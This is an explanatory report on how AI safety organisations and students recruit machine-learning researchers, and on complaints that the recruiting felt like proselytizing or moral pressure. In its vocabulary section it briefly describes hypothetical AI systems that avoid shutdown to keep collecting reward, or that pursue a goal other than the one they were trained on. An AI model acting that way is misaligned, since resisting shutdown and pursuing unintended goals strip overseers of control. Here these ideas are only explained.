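# Complaints of proselytizing and moral pressure in recruiting machine-learning researchers to AI safety

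## Who recruits machine-learning researchers to AI safety, and how

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. This report concerns the part that tries to prevent catastrophes from future systems that reason and plan better than people do, pursue goals their makers did not intend, and cannot be stopped. Much of the necessary expertise is in machine learning (ML), the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, but most people in ML work on something else. Since the late 2010s, a loose collection of students, researchers, non-profits and donors has tried to recruit them. Many joined gladly, while others disliked the way recruiters approached them.

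### What recruiters ask for, and why

The smallest change recruiters ask of researchers is a new research topic. Marius Hobbhahn, who discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics while he was an ML student in Tübingen, advised proposing a step close to the person's current work (*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, 2022). Someone who trains systems by reward might study how to design the reward, and someone who makes neural networks more capable might study interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside them. A change of job is a bigger request, and can mean leaving a university lab for a non-profit or for the safety team of a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some people make even bigger changes, and Kairos (2026), a non-profit that supports campus AI safety groups,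 reports that more of its recruits now drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs in other industries to enter the field.

The academics Hobbhahn met knew that AI safety was not an established field and that they might struggle to publish in it. Most were more open to the problem than he had expected, but few changed what they worked on, and many preferred to redescribe their existing research to make it sound like safety work.

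To the recruiters, the stakes make career concerns such as citation counts look minor. Sam Bowman, now a research lead at Anthropic, wrote in a 2022 guide for newcomers from mainstream ML that safety researchers broadly agreed the danger could become concrete within about 4 to 25 years, and that it carried a more than 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. Career concerns matter more to doctoral students who don't believe this and have a thesis to finish.

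Another argument for recruiting is that it can achieve more than the same time spent on research. Asya Bergal funds this kind of work at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) compares spending a little time on safety research with spending it getting an equally talented friend to do safety research for life. The friend's career would nearly double what the persuader achieves. Bergal concedes that this holds only if the persuasion works and the research forgone was not worth more. The argument helps explain how much organised effort goes into recruiting.

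The field's small size adds to the appeal. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, 300 of them technical, and about 1,100 in 2025. Recruiters contrast such numbers with the far larger workforce in capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems more able rather than safer. (People dispute the boundary, since a model that follows instructions better is also more useful.) Evan Osgood learned at a summer programme for teenagers in Berkeley that the world had around 100 safety researchers and thousands of people working on capabilities, according to *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a feature in 34th Street Magazine, a University of Pennsylvania student publication. The figure of 100 looks low beside McAleese's, but safety researchers were still heavily outnumbered.

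### The communities behind the effort

In his guide, now useful as a historical document, Bowman distinguished the people doing safety research from two social movements that many of them came from. Members of the first, effective altruism (EA), try to do the most good with limited resources. They took an interest in global catastrophes because few others did, and those with computing skills gradually moved into AI. Members of the second, the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong, try to apply reason and science to everyday life and to large personal decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, helped start the community, and much early AI safety writing appeared on its forum. Members of both movements often discuss existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent disaster.

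Bowman wrote the guide as a sympathetic insider, to help newcomers. It nevertheless includes his recollection that an early rationalist organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, was known for workshops that "pushed participants hard to work on AI risks".

Much of what Bowman described has since closed or changed. The FTX Future Fund, which he listed among the influential institutions, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it. The exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the field's earliest academic centres, in 2024, and Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more of the people now doing valuable safety work came through EA, and that newcomers today more often encounter AI safety directly. EA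 groups have also moved towards AI. According to 34th Street Magazine, when Hazem Hassan set out to revive Penn's EA club, he found that every former organiser had either graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety".

Insiders call the organised side of recruitment "field-building", which means bringing people, money and institutions into a research field. Coefficient Giving uses "capacity-building" to mean much the same.

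### Whom they approach, and through which channels

Undergraduates usually meet AI safety through a campus group. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post article reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, counted about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe where such groups had appeared within eighteen months, many with leaders on donor-funded fellowships. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped organise Stanford's group, announced it with a drawing of a tree in which a broad body of students formed the soil and the most promising would rise through the trunk. He also wrote that the group would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because the field's reputation was already delicate.

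Such groups typically run a reading group, where newcomers work through a set curriculum together. By mid-2023, 100 students had completed the Stanford group's discussions. Organisers also hold one-to-ones, which are scheduled private conversations to introduce someone to the ideas and to possible careers, and take students on retreats with professionals from the field. Friendships also help with recruitment. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard, made most of his close friends there, and told Bergal that he probably owes his job at the safety non-profit Redwood Research to a conversation in a hot tub at a retreat. Kairos now regards short residential workshops as the best way to move people who already know the arguments into full-time work, and planned six between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people.

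Recruiters have relied more on direct contact to reach doctoral students, faculty and company staff. The non-profit Arkose held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced ML professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It told potential donors on the funding site Manifund that about two-thirds of its calls came from direct emails to doctoral students, postdocs, professors and people in industry. On a call, staff went through the reasons to work on catastrophic risk, discussed research close to the person's interests, offered introductions, and then set goals with the person. Arkose reported that 78% of those it spoke to said the first call had sped up their involvement. People who dislike being emailed by strangers about catastrophe mostly never took the call, so that figure doesn't show how recipients felt about the emails.

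Research interviews have also served as outreach. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest ML conferences. Gates presented the standard arguments about AI risk and asked some of the researchers whether they would consider working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested, nearly all on the condition that they learn more or find a specific problem or incentive. This share is probably inflated, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Those who were not interested tended to feel that the problem was not theirs to address. Five to six months later, 51% of participants said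 the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

Conferences are another way to reach established researchers. In February 2023, people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and two universities held a two-day meeting for 80 prominent ML researchers. *Alignment Workshop talks*, the collection of recordings, opens with a talk by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, on the possibility of human-level AI. The safety organisation FAR.AI hosted a follow-up in New Orleans that December, just before NeurIPS. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* records 149 participants, and more than 500 guests at the evening social. Being invited by peers with standing in the field is a rather different experience from hearing a student organiser's pitch.

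Training programmes take people who have mostly decided to work on AI safety. MATS (2026) offers twelve weeks of funded research, mainly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from frontier AI companies and non-profits. It welcomes technical researchers with no ML background. By MATS's own count, 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency and security.

### From 2014 to 2026

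In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which spread the idea of an uncontrollable AI well beyond the forums. In 2015 someone gave Hobbhahn a copy in his first week at university. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority. Most mainstream ML researchers took little notice. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) says that 5 of the 35 papers accepted for that year's workshop on safe ML at the conference ICLR dealt with long-term safety. Campus recruiting, much of it through EA, increased in the early 2020s, as did residential workshops. The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* believed theirs was the first workshop at a top ML conference to discuss existential risk explicitly.

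ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the same month FTX collapsed. By May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about AI, and many well-known researchers had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Recruiters no longer had to introduce the subject from scratch. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), the ML professor David Krueger said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe". By 2025 safety was fashionable in computer science departments and applications to MATS had soared. That year Open Philanthropy handed its support for organisers of campus AI safety groups to a specialist body, as Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025) announced, and Arkose closed for lack of money. SPAR, a research mentorship programme run by Kairos, drew 6,000 applications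 in its latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Programmes with that many applicants have less need to pursue researchers, and many of the complaints date from before interest grew.

### The complaints, and the evidence for them

People who objected to the recruiting made four main complaints. Some said that recruiters were proselytizing, or trying to convert them to a belief and a way of life, instead of explaining a view and letting them judge it. Some found the conversation full of terms from blog posts that nobody in their field used. Some distrusted the money spent on meals, travel and stipends, which was on a scale they had not seen in student societies or academic workshops. Others felt moral pressure because the recruiter, or the argument, made it seem wrong to refuse and carry on with ordinary research.

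Most evidence about these complaints comes from individuals describing what happened to them, and much of it concerns EA student groups in general, not ML researchers. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (Hawking, 2022) gives one of the fullest accounts of conversion-style recruiting, based on university EA groups. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of Toronto's EA club, was also describing EA when she called her mentors "proselytize-y" in 34th Street Magazine. There is less testimony about ML researchers, but it includes Hobbhahn's notes on his own conversations and press interviews with a few academics. Using the student evidence for ML is reasonable because campus EA groups led many students into AI safety, but a professor who gets a cold email is in a different position from a first-year at a club night.

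The people reporting these problems also tend to have some sympathy for AI safety. Hawking had read rationalist writing before university and stayed interested in the ideas after the local group put him off. Lin found EA intellectually interesting but quit. Hobbhahn, who warns that most academics really dislike alarmism, later founded the safety organisation Apollo Research. Bergal acknowledges that outreach can alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, but thinks the benefits have been much larger. Their sympathy makes it hard to dismiss the complaints as hostility to AI safety. It also means that these accounts mostly leave out people who were repelled outright and had no reason to write a long forum post about it.

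The surveys also miss people who did not stay. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people working on catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, what had shaped their careers, and 25% named a university group among their top four influences. Bergal notes that the sample was ad hoc and that respondents knew a funder was asking. Hawking points out that a student who leaves an introductory talk and never returns seldom says why, and has every reason to give a vague answer if asked.

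Controlled evidence is even scarcer. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Field asked about their beliefs before and after the reading. This design can compare written arguments, but it can't show the effect of hearing the same argument in person from an eager organiser, and nobody appears to have run that experiment. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and some of the respondents were safety researchers from a fellowship.

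There is very little systematic data on faculty, the group whose opinion counts for most with students. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive of anyone he met, but warned that he had spoken to only a handful of professors. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, a small study by a field-builder, also found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research. Neither source shows whether the less sympathetic researchers disliked the recruiting, disagreed with the arguments, or were sceptical because they had watched earlier waves of AI enthusiasm come to nothing.

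## How a recruiting conversation comes to feel like an attempt at conversion

In most recruiting contacts, someone invites a newcomer to talk, explains why AI might be dangerous, answers objections, then makes a suggestion about the newcomer's career and often sends a follow-up message. Organisers can have good reasons for each step, and the newcomer can still conclude that someone is trying to convert them. In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Hawking describes how this felt to students meeting EA. The accounts involving ML researchers come mostly from the people who approached them, chiefly Hobbhahn, Gates and the staff of Arkose.

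### The invitation

Hawking's local EA group advertised that any student could book a walk with a committee member to talk about effective altruism and get career advice. The offer felt off to Hawking, though an organiser would probably see it as generous. Every student society was trying to seem friendly, but this one seemed to be trying too hard, and it reminded him of student religious groups. When he asked around, people confidently told him that EA wanted to trick him into signing away his future income, so he stayed away. One commenter on his essay thought such wariness was sound, because strangers who put a lot into you probably want a lot back.

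ML professionals are more likely to get an email. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 of them a week, using a database of researchers, and 2.3% responded.

Gates later explained that the invitation to the interviews described a study of how active AI researchers perceive AI and the future of the field, and didn't mention AI safety. This was a sensible way to avoid hearing only from people who already cared about the subject, but participants heard the case for AI safety only once the interview was under way, and could reasonably have wondered whether this was research or recruitment. Few seem to have held it against Gates, since *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted about five months later replied.

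### The conversation, and the notes on it

Hawking's most concrete complaints were that some organisers introduced people to EA by reading a script aloud, and that some tracked students in customer-relationship software, the kind sales teams use. Hawking said these records included details of private conversations, which organisers had entered without asking.

Organisers have innocent reasons for using scripts and keeping notes on students. A script helps an inexperienced volunteer remember the caveats, and notes keep different organisers from asking a student the same questions. But a student who learns of the script may decide that the speaker's enthusiasm had little to do with them, and learning of the database may make a friendly chat seem like an intake interview. One of Hawking's friends said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to recruit him with a speech someone else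 had written, even if its beliefs seemed harmless. Hawking was struck that many organisers did not expect anyone to mind. As a rule of thumb, he proposed that organisers avoid any practice that many people would find creepy if they learned of it.

James, who worked on student outreach at the Global Challenges Project, published a long and friendly reply. He agreed with all of Hawking's specific advice and particularly liked the idea of asking people outside EA whether a practice seemed weird. He had no firm view on the databases but disliked the business jargon.

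ML researchers have given no comparable testimony about scripts. Arkose's calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96% of the people it spoke to had only one. Someone who books a call with an organisation that openly promotes AI safety knows roughly what the call is for, while a student who goes for a walk with a new acquaintance may not know the purpose of the walk.

### The argument

Hobbhahn found that when he opened with human extinction, academics tended to think he wanted attention or was trying a "Pascal's mugging", an argument for making a large sacrifice because of a tiny chance of an enormous outcome. He found this understandable. He is sceptical himself when someone says that overuse of fertiliser will drive humanity extinct, because he can't think of a detailed mechanism, and most people hearing about AI risk for the first time can't think of one either.

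Researchers responded better to technical problems. They already knew that neural networks are hard to see inside and can fail on inputs unlike their training data. Often it was enough to ask them how good GPT-3 was, how fast language models were improving, and what could go wrong in ten years if nobody could understand or control a similar system. Most of the academics still found deliberate misuse, such as a state using AI for surveillance, much more plausible than harm nobody intended. After some discussion, they usually agreed that worrying about unintended harm was less crazy than it had sounded.

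How people responded also depended on their career stage. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, but they were years away from doing research and sometimes lacked the background to discuss details. Doctoral students could follow the technical argument and were mostly interested, but many had already committed to a research path. Senior people were less receptive. Hobbhahn suggested this was because they remembered earlier AI hype, their status depended on their current field, and they outranked him. He guessed that the senior academics who did take him seriously were those who expected AI to transform society soon, though he thought his sample was too small to generalise from.

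Starting with the technical problem is awkward because it puts off the subject of extinction, which came up in many of Hobbhahn's conversations only after half an hour or so. One reader worried that avoiding the subject would give academics the wrong idea of what AI safety is. Hobbhahn replied that he advised only against starting there. Most teachers also leave the hardest material until later, and I don't think anyone could call that deceptive in itself. The delay looks worse when an organiser plans it around what the listener will tolerate. EA groups have reportedly ordered whole series of events from the least strange ideas to the strangest, and some people feel uneasy when they find out.

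### The answers to objections

A friend of Hawking's joined an introductory EA course at another university. In the first session, the organisers laid out the basic arguments and encouraged criticism, so he offered some. They thanked him but gave no reply that satisfied him, then built on the claims he had disputed and never returned to his objection. He later used "too EA" to describe anything that appears to invite you to choose for yourself while pushing you in a particular direction.

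Hawking imagined two students in such a session. Alice has met communists and crypto enthusiasts, and expects people with a new worldview to have arguments she can't immediately answer. She raises objections, is thanked for them and leaves unimpressed. Bob has arrived at university without much direction and would like someone to tell him what to do. He finds the arguments thrilling but couldn't say how he would know if they were wrong. Hawking feared that groups would gradually fill up with people like Bob. A commenter fairly objected that one could as easily invent a sceptic who joins and a believer who leaves for another society. The example is best read as an explanation of how a group might lose its critics, not as evidence of how often that happens.

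Hobbhahn noticed that while he was trying to convince people, he was less willing to engage with their criticism, because he was treating his belief as correct rather than as his best working hypothesis. He later advised recruiters not to dismiss an objection even when the counterargument seemed obvious, since the listener might be thinking about the subject for the first time.

A more practical reason to listen to ML researchers is that they often know more than the recruiter. Academics pointed Hobbhahn to technical work on interpretability and robustness that he had not known about, and caught missing steps in his reasoning. A student organiser who thanks an ML professor for an objection and moves on loses that help and probably the chance to recruit the professor.

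### The career suggestion and the follow-up

Another of Hawking's friends went to an introductory EA talk and liked the ideas. She now works in a career that 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, rates among the best for direct impact. But she never joined EA, because she got the sense that nobody could be only partly involved.

Hawking thought her field had room for partly committed people, but he made an exception for AI safety. He wrote that one person actually doing safety work is worth more than a hundred ML researchers who think it sounds important but won't change careers. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to press researchers to change careers and little reason to value a sympathetic professor who doesn't.

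Hobbhahn valued that professor much more highly. Academics who never work on safety still teach the next generation, review papers and help decide who gets funding, so it matters whether they see the field as reasonable or as science fiction paid for by billionaires. His argument seems stronger for academia, because the field needs reviewers and supervisors there as well as recruits, and a recruiter who pushes too hard may lose all of them.

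After the call, Arkose offered to check on people's progress towards their goals, and 114 of the 311 accepted. A reminder is useful to someone who means to read a paper or apply for a grant but keeps putting it off. Someone less sure may feel that a stranger is checking whether they have changed their mind. Arkose made the check-ins optional, which probably spared most of the people who would have disliked them.

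After 223 calls, Arkose told donors on Manifund that 12 people had answered its six-month questionnaire. Five had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Arkose also acknowledged that some people had found the calls actively unhelpful, though it believed such cases were rare and offered to show donors examples.

### Convincing and explaining

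When Hobbhahn first talked to people about AI safety, he tried to convince them that it mattered a lot and that they should consider working on it. Most of these conversations felt like failures, because people seldom change their lives after one talk. To the listener, he wrote, this approach can feel like being bothered by Jehovah's Witnesses or by someone selling a fake Gucci bag. He switched to explaining why some people work on the problem, showing the listener a few ways into it and hoping for the best. An explanation gives the listener more control, including the freedom to disagree.

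Recruiters who want to convince a researcher and recruiters who want to explain the case for AI risk can use the same arguments, but they respond differently when the researcher says no. If a professor understands the case and goes back to their own research, a recruiter who wanted to convince them will be disappointed, while one who wanted to explain the case will have achieved most of their goal.

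James gave student organisers much the same advice: "A patient EA carefully explains ideas, a hurried EA aims to persuade." He was speaking partly from experience. When he first got involved in EA, he was fervent and confused that people could disagree, or agree and then do nothing, and he argued back unconvincingly. He now thought that organisers should give people a chance to hear the ideas and accept that some won't like them.

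Hobbhahn recommended explaining partly because it got a better reception, so a recruiter could adopt it as a more effective sales technique without sharing the attitude behind it. Hawking's friend encountered something similar on the introductory course, from organisers who asked for criticism and carried on regardless.

Still, Hobbhahn described most of his conversations as pretty positive and knew of people who had entered AI safety because of them. His approach and the setting probably helped. At a symposium for about 150 European ML doctoral students, he and a colleague put up a poster headed "AI safety introduction—questions welcome", which let people come to him. He was also a doctoral student himself. His is the only account of these conversations, and people who found him tiresome may have been too polite to say so, but it is evidence against the idea that ML researchers generally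 dislike being approached about AI risk.

He returned to the subject in a comment for LessWrong's review of posts from 2022. By then he was talking less to academics and more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and he found people much more receptive. Most still didn't change what they did, but more than he had expected spread the message or meaningfully changed course, though he put the share at probably under one in ten.

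Gates's interviews suggest that a researcher who listens with interest but says no may still act on the conversation later. Twelve researchers later reported doing something new at work, and none of them had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. A recruiter who judged those conversations by immediate agreement would have counted all 12 as failures. The evidence is weak, however, because 12 is a small number and Gates did not ask everyone whether they would be interested.

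### What happens when recruiters have a target

Organisers who would prefer to explain may still have to show results. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups, has long aimed to increase the number of "highly-engaged EAs". In a reply to the forum question *What's the argument against CEA being 10x it's current size*, CEA defined them as people who care impartially about others to some degree, think very carefully about how to help, and take significant action, most likely through their careers. An organiser can see whether someone has changed their career plans much more easily than they can measure how carefully that person thinks.

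Hawking explains what follows with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The people who set the strategy imagined a larger movement that was also thoughtful and open to criticism. By the time their plan reached a second-year student, it had become an instruction to make other people enthusiastic and increase the number of highly engaged members by the end of the year.

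Suppose an organiser has one free evening and can spend it with Alice or Bob. Bob may count towards the recruitment total by summer, while Alice may take two years or never count. If the organiser's eagerness wins over one student and repels five, the total still goes up by one, because the five look the same as students who were never interested. This can happen without cynicism, though one organiser admitted to Hawking that, if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them.

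James doubted that the target was to blame. He said most of the group leaders he knew were overstretched students who had a few hours a week for outreach and spent them with people who already agreed, because that was easier. He thought most groups were too small and chaotic to optimise well for anything. He also said that pressure from funders to produce highly engaged members would be very bad, and asked anyone who had experienced it to tell him.

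At least one such report exists, though it is second-hand. A forum user said that a local organiser funded by CEA had told them the funding's renewal depended on how many people the organiser directed towards careers focused on the long-term future. The head of CEA's groups team answered that CEA and its funders did care about career changes, but also about other things, such as new institutions and how welcoming a group was. James and Hawking could both be right about different groups. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy, since extra staff would help an overstretched group but would only help a group with a bad target to meet that target.

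CEA still concentrates on committed people. *Building sustainable momentum*, its progress report on 2025, prioritizes increasing the number of people in the later stages of its "funnel", on the grounds that they best reflect CEA's actual impact.

Arkose, a programme for ML researchers, considered it a great outcome if a call brought forward a senior researcher's involvement by one to three months. It asked about this straight after the call, but only about half of callers answered. Gates, more unusually, counted the people an outreach project had annoyed, whom a count of new recruits would have missed. In a pilot, 28 AI researchers worked through about five hours of readings and questions on AI safety. Gates's *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023) reports that two of them seemed highly interested afterwards and another six fairly interested, while two seemed "actively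 aggravated". Gates did not think this ratio was good enough to expand the project.

### Turning private conversations into a campaign

In 2022 a behavioural scientist posted a "grand strategy" on the EA Forum to recruit all capabilities researchers into AI safety until someone solved the alignment problem. Volunteers would rely mainly on one-to-one conversations, refine their approach by trial and error, and teach it to newcomers, who would then teach others. The author also suggested running experiments to find out what persuades researchers, trying to make safety work more prestigious than capabilities work, and possibly wining and dining researchers.

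One reader who had received the plan to talk to everyone in the field by email replied to it publicly. More than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2019, and including engineers would bring the total into the hundreds of thousands, so the conversations would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours. Some prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. The reader also warned that researchers might find it weird, or even ethically objectionable, for an organised group to try to get them alone and change their minds, and that clumsy attempts could make them more confident that they were right to dismiss AI risk.

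A collaborator on the plan replied that the task was far smaller, because fewer than 1,000 people were really advancing general AI capabilities. He proposed practising on lower-stakes people first and approaching the important ones once the arguments were well developed. This answers the objection about numbers but strengthens the other objection. A researcher who enjoyed a frank talk with a colleague would see it differently after learning that the colleague had rehearsed it on less important people. The plan's author thanked the critic and accepted many of the points, while other readers liked the idea. The exchange is evidence that recruiters disagreed about such tactics, but not that anyone carried out the campaign.

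Gates, who had interviewed many experienced researchers, warned in *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022) that outreach done badly could do more damage with such researchers than with students. Gates wanted to find out whether others could hold these conversations, but called this the "highest-risk" project on the list and thought it might quickly prove a bad idea. Candidates for the work needed to know the safety literature and be tactful about academic status, which Gates thought was more complicated among senior researchers than outsiders could see. In *AI safety field building projects I'd like to see* (2022), Akash also urged anyone planning such outreach to consult experienced people first.

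Gates went on to found Arkose and made its first calls, then successfully handed them over to Victoria Brook, whose background was in medicine and neuroscience. Among those who gave feedback, 79% of Gates's callers and 76% of Brook's said the call had sped up their involvement. Only 38 of Brook's callers gave feedback, and all of them had chosen to take a call. Even so, the figures suggest that a well-prepared outsider can talk to ML researchers about AI risk without putting them off. Arkose grew slowly because it did not want experienced professionals to come away thinking of AI safety as "junior or inexpert".

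## Insider vocabulary, blog posts and closed venues

A tactful, well-prepared recruiter can still lose an ML researcher by using unfamiliar terms or following up with a link to a blog. AI safety grew up largely outside universities, and people in it developed their own terms and places to publish. This helps insiders talk to each other quickly, but someone who learned the field from conference papers may take them for a club whose members haven't read the literature.

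### Four terms in ordinary machine-learning language

"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. An ML researcher might say that for many different reward functions the best policy avoids shutdown, because a system that is off collects no more reward. This is a claim about optimal policies, so the researcher can ask whether real training produces anything close to one. Someone who hears only the term doesn't have a specific claim to question, and may suspect that an impressive name is being used in place of an argument.

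"Inner alignment" is the problem of getting a trained model to adopt the goal its developers trained it on. For example, an agent trained on a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level may learn to run right instead of fetching the coin, and nobody will notice until someone moves the coin. ML researchers would call this poor generalisation under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. They have studied such failures for years and may wonder why this one needs a new name. A reasonable answer is that under distribution shift a model often just gets worse at its task, whereas this agent still plays skilfully but pursues the wrong goal. If a recruiter doesn't explain this, the researcher may conclude that the recruiter has never heard of distribution shift.

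"X-risk" is short for existential risk, a term with no real equivalent in ML, where people usually measure failure in error rates. The abbreviation is easy to explain, but it marks the speaker as someone who often discusses human extinction.

"P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field cites 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. ML researchers usually work with probabilities of defined events, which they can check against data. But people often give a p(doom) without a deadline or a definition of doom, so the notation can look falsely precise.

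Even the term "AI safety" can confuse people. In May 2026 an EA organiser in San Francisco, formerly at Google, used LinkedIn to offer career calls to laid-off tech workers, who were mostly not ML researchers. Callers from "trust and safety", the industry's name for work such as content moderation, assumed that AI safety meant the same job applied to chatbots. The organiser had expected callers who were already "AIS-pilled" (*Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*, 2026) and spent many of the calls explaining the field.

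### How many experts know the terms

Field asked the 111 experts how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ML. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The figure was 33% for the alignment problem and 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It was 77% for "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. (The survey's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

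Many of the experts were also unfamiliar with terms from their own field. About 43% barely knew "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for fitting a model by minimising its average error on the training data, and 41% barely knew Markov random fields. Experts evidently manage without much of their field's jargon. But an ML researcher can look up an unfamiliar ML term in a standard textbook, whereas a search for "coherent extrapolated volition" mostly turns up writing by the community that coined it.

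People who knew AI safety terms tended to take the risk a little more seriously. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

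This is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry about the risk, so they could account for a good part of the correlation.

I think two other results matter more for a recruiter. Knowing the terms was almost unrelated to whether respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% thought they should. Also, 51% expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, but only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so many experts already accept something close to the idea without having learned its name.

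### What ML researchers thought of the reading

After a conversation, a recruiter usually sends something to read. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) tested eight introductory items on about 28 people, drawn at random from authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In this test, part of the same pilot that left two participants aggravated, everyone went through the items in the same order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

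| Overall rank | Item | Session in which participants met it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" (introduction and first three posts) | 2 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (talk) | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 1 |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 7 |
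| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" (talk) | 5 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (talk) | 3 |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written by and for ML people. The three lowest-ranked pieces were popular among effective altruists, and Gates and Burns also thought they were great, which suggests that recruiters shouldn't choose readings based on their own taste. But a piece by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, ranked second, and one by Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback, ranked sixth.

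In their written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and wanted material that was "realistic" and not "speculative". Few of these complaints are about vocabulary, so replacing unfamiliar words would not resolve most of them. They fit Steinhardt's distinction, which Field quotes, between an engineering approach, in which researchers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, and a philosophical approach, in which they start from very advanced systems and allow thought experiments that are implausible given today's models.

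The ranking is less precise than it looks. Gates and Burns treated second and third place as roughly tied, and likewise fourth and fifth. On liking alone, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, and a reader calculated that a gap at least that large would appear by chance 29% of the time if the two were equally popular. Participants could see who had written each item, so they may have been rating reputations. The order may also have mattered, because the three least popular items came consecutively in the middle, starting with Carlsmith's talk, and irritation with it could have carried over to the next two. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because the last two items did well.

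Gates and Burns also didn't ask whether any item had changed the reader's mind. Whether a researcher enjoys an essay doesn't determine whether they keep thinking about it.

### Where the work appears

Much AI safety research has appeared first, or only, on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site run by the same team. In *Publish or perish* (2023), David Krueger, the ML professor quoted earlier, described urging safety researchers outside academia to write up their work for ML conferences. They told him that they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write ML papers, and were too busy. Krueger concluded that funders should perhaps require them to produce work others could follow. More cynically, he suggested that not publishing puts a "moat" around a researcher's work, because newcomers have to come through that researcher and nobody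 more skilled turns up to make the work obsolete.

Krueger said he was not accusing anyone of bad motives. One commenter thought it much more likely that academic writing is boring and frustrating, so people exaggerate how much of a burden it would be. That seems the better explanation, but outsiders face the same barrier whatever the reason.

Another reader doubted that there was a barrier, because forum posts are free and less cryptic than papers. An ML researcher with an academic background, who now worked in mainstream ML, disagreed. This researcher often found research on LessWrong even harder to understand than papers, and had heard the same from others in the field. When another commenter showed LessWrong articles to people working in ML, some assumed that an author they had never heard of was unknown for a reason, and some said the argument had so little connection to code or mathematics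 that they couldn't even call it wrong.

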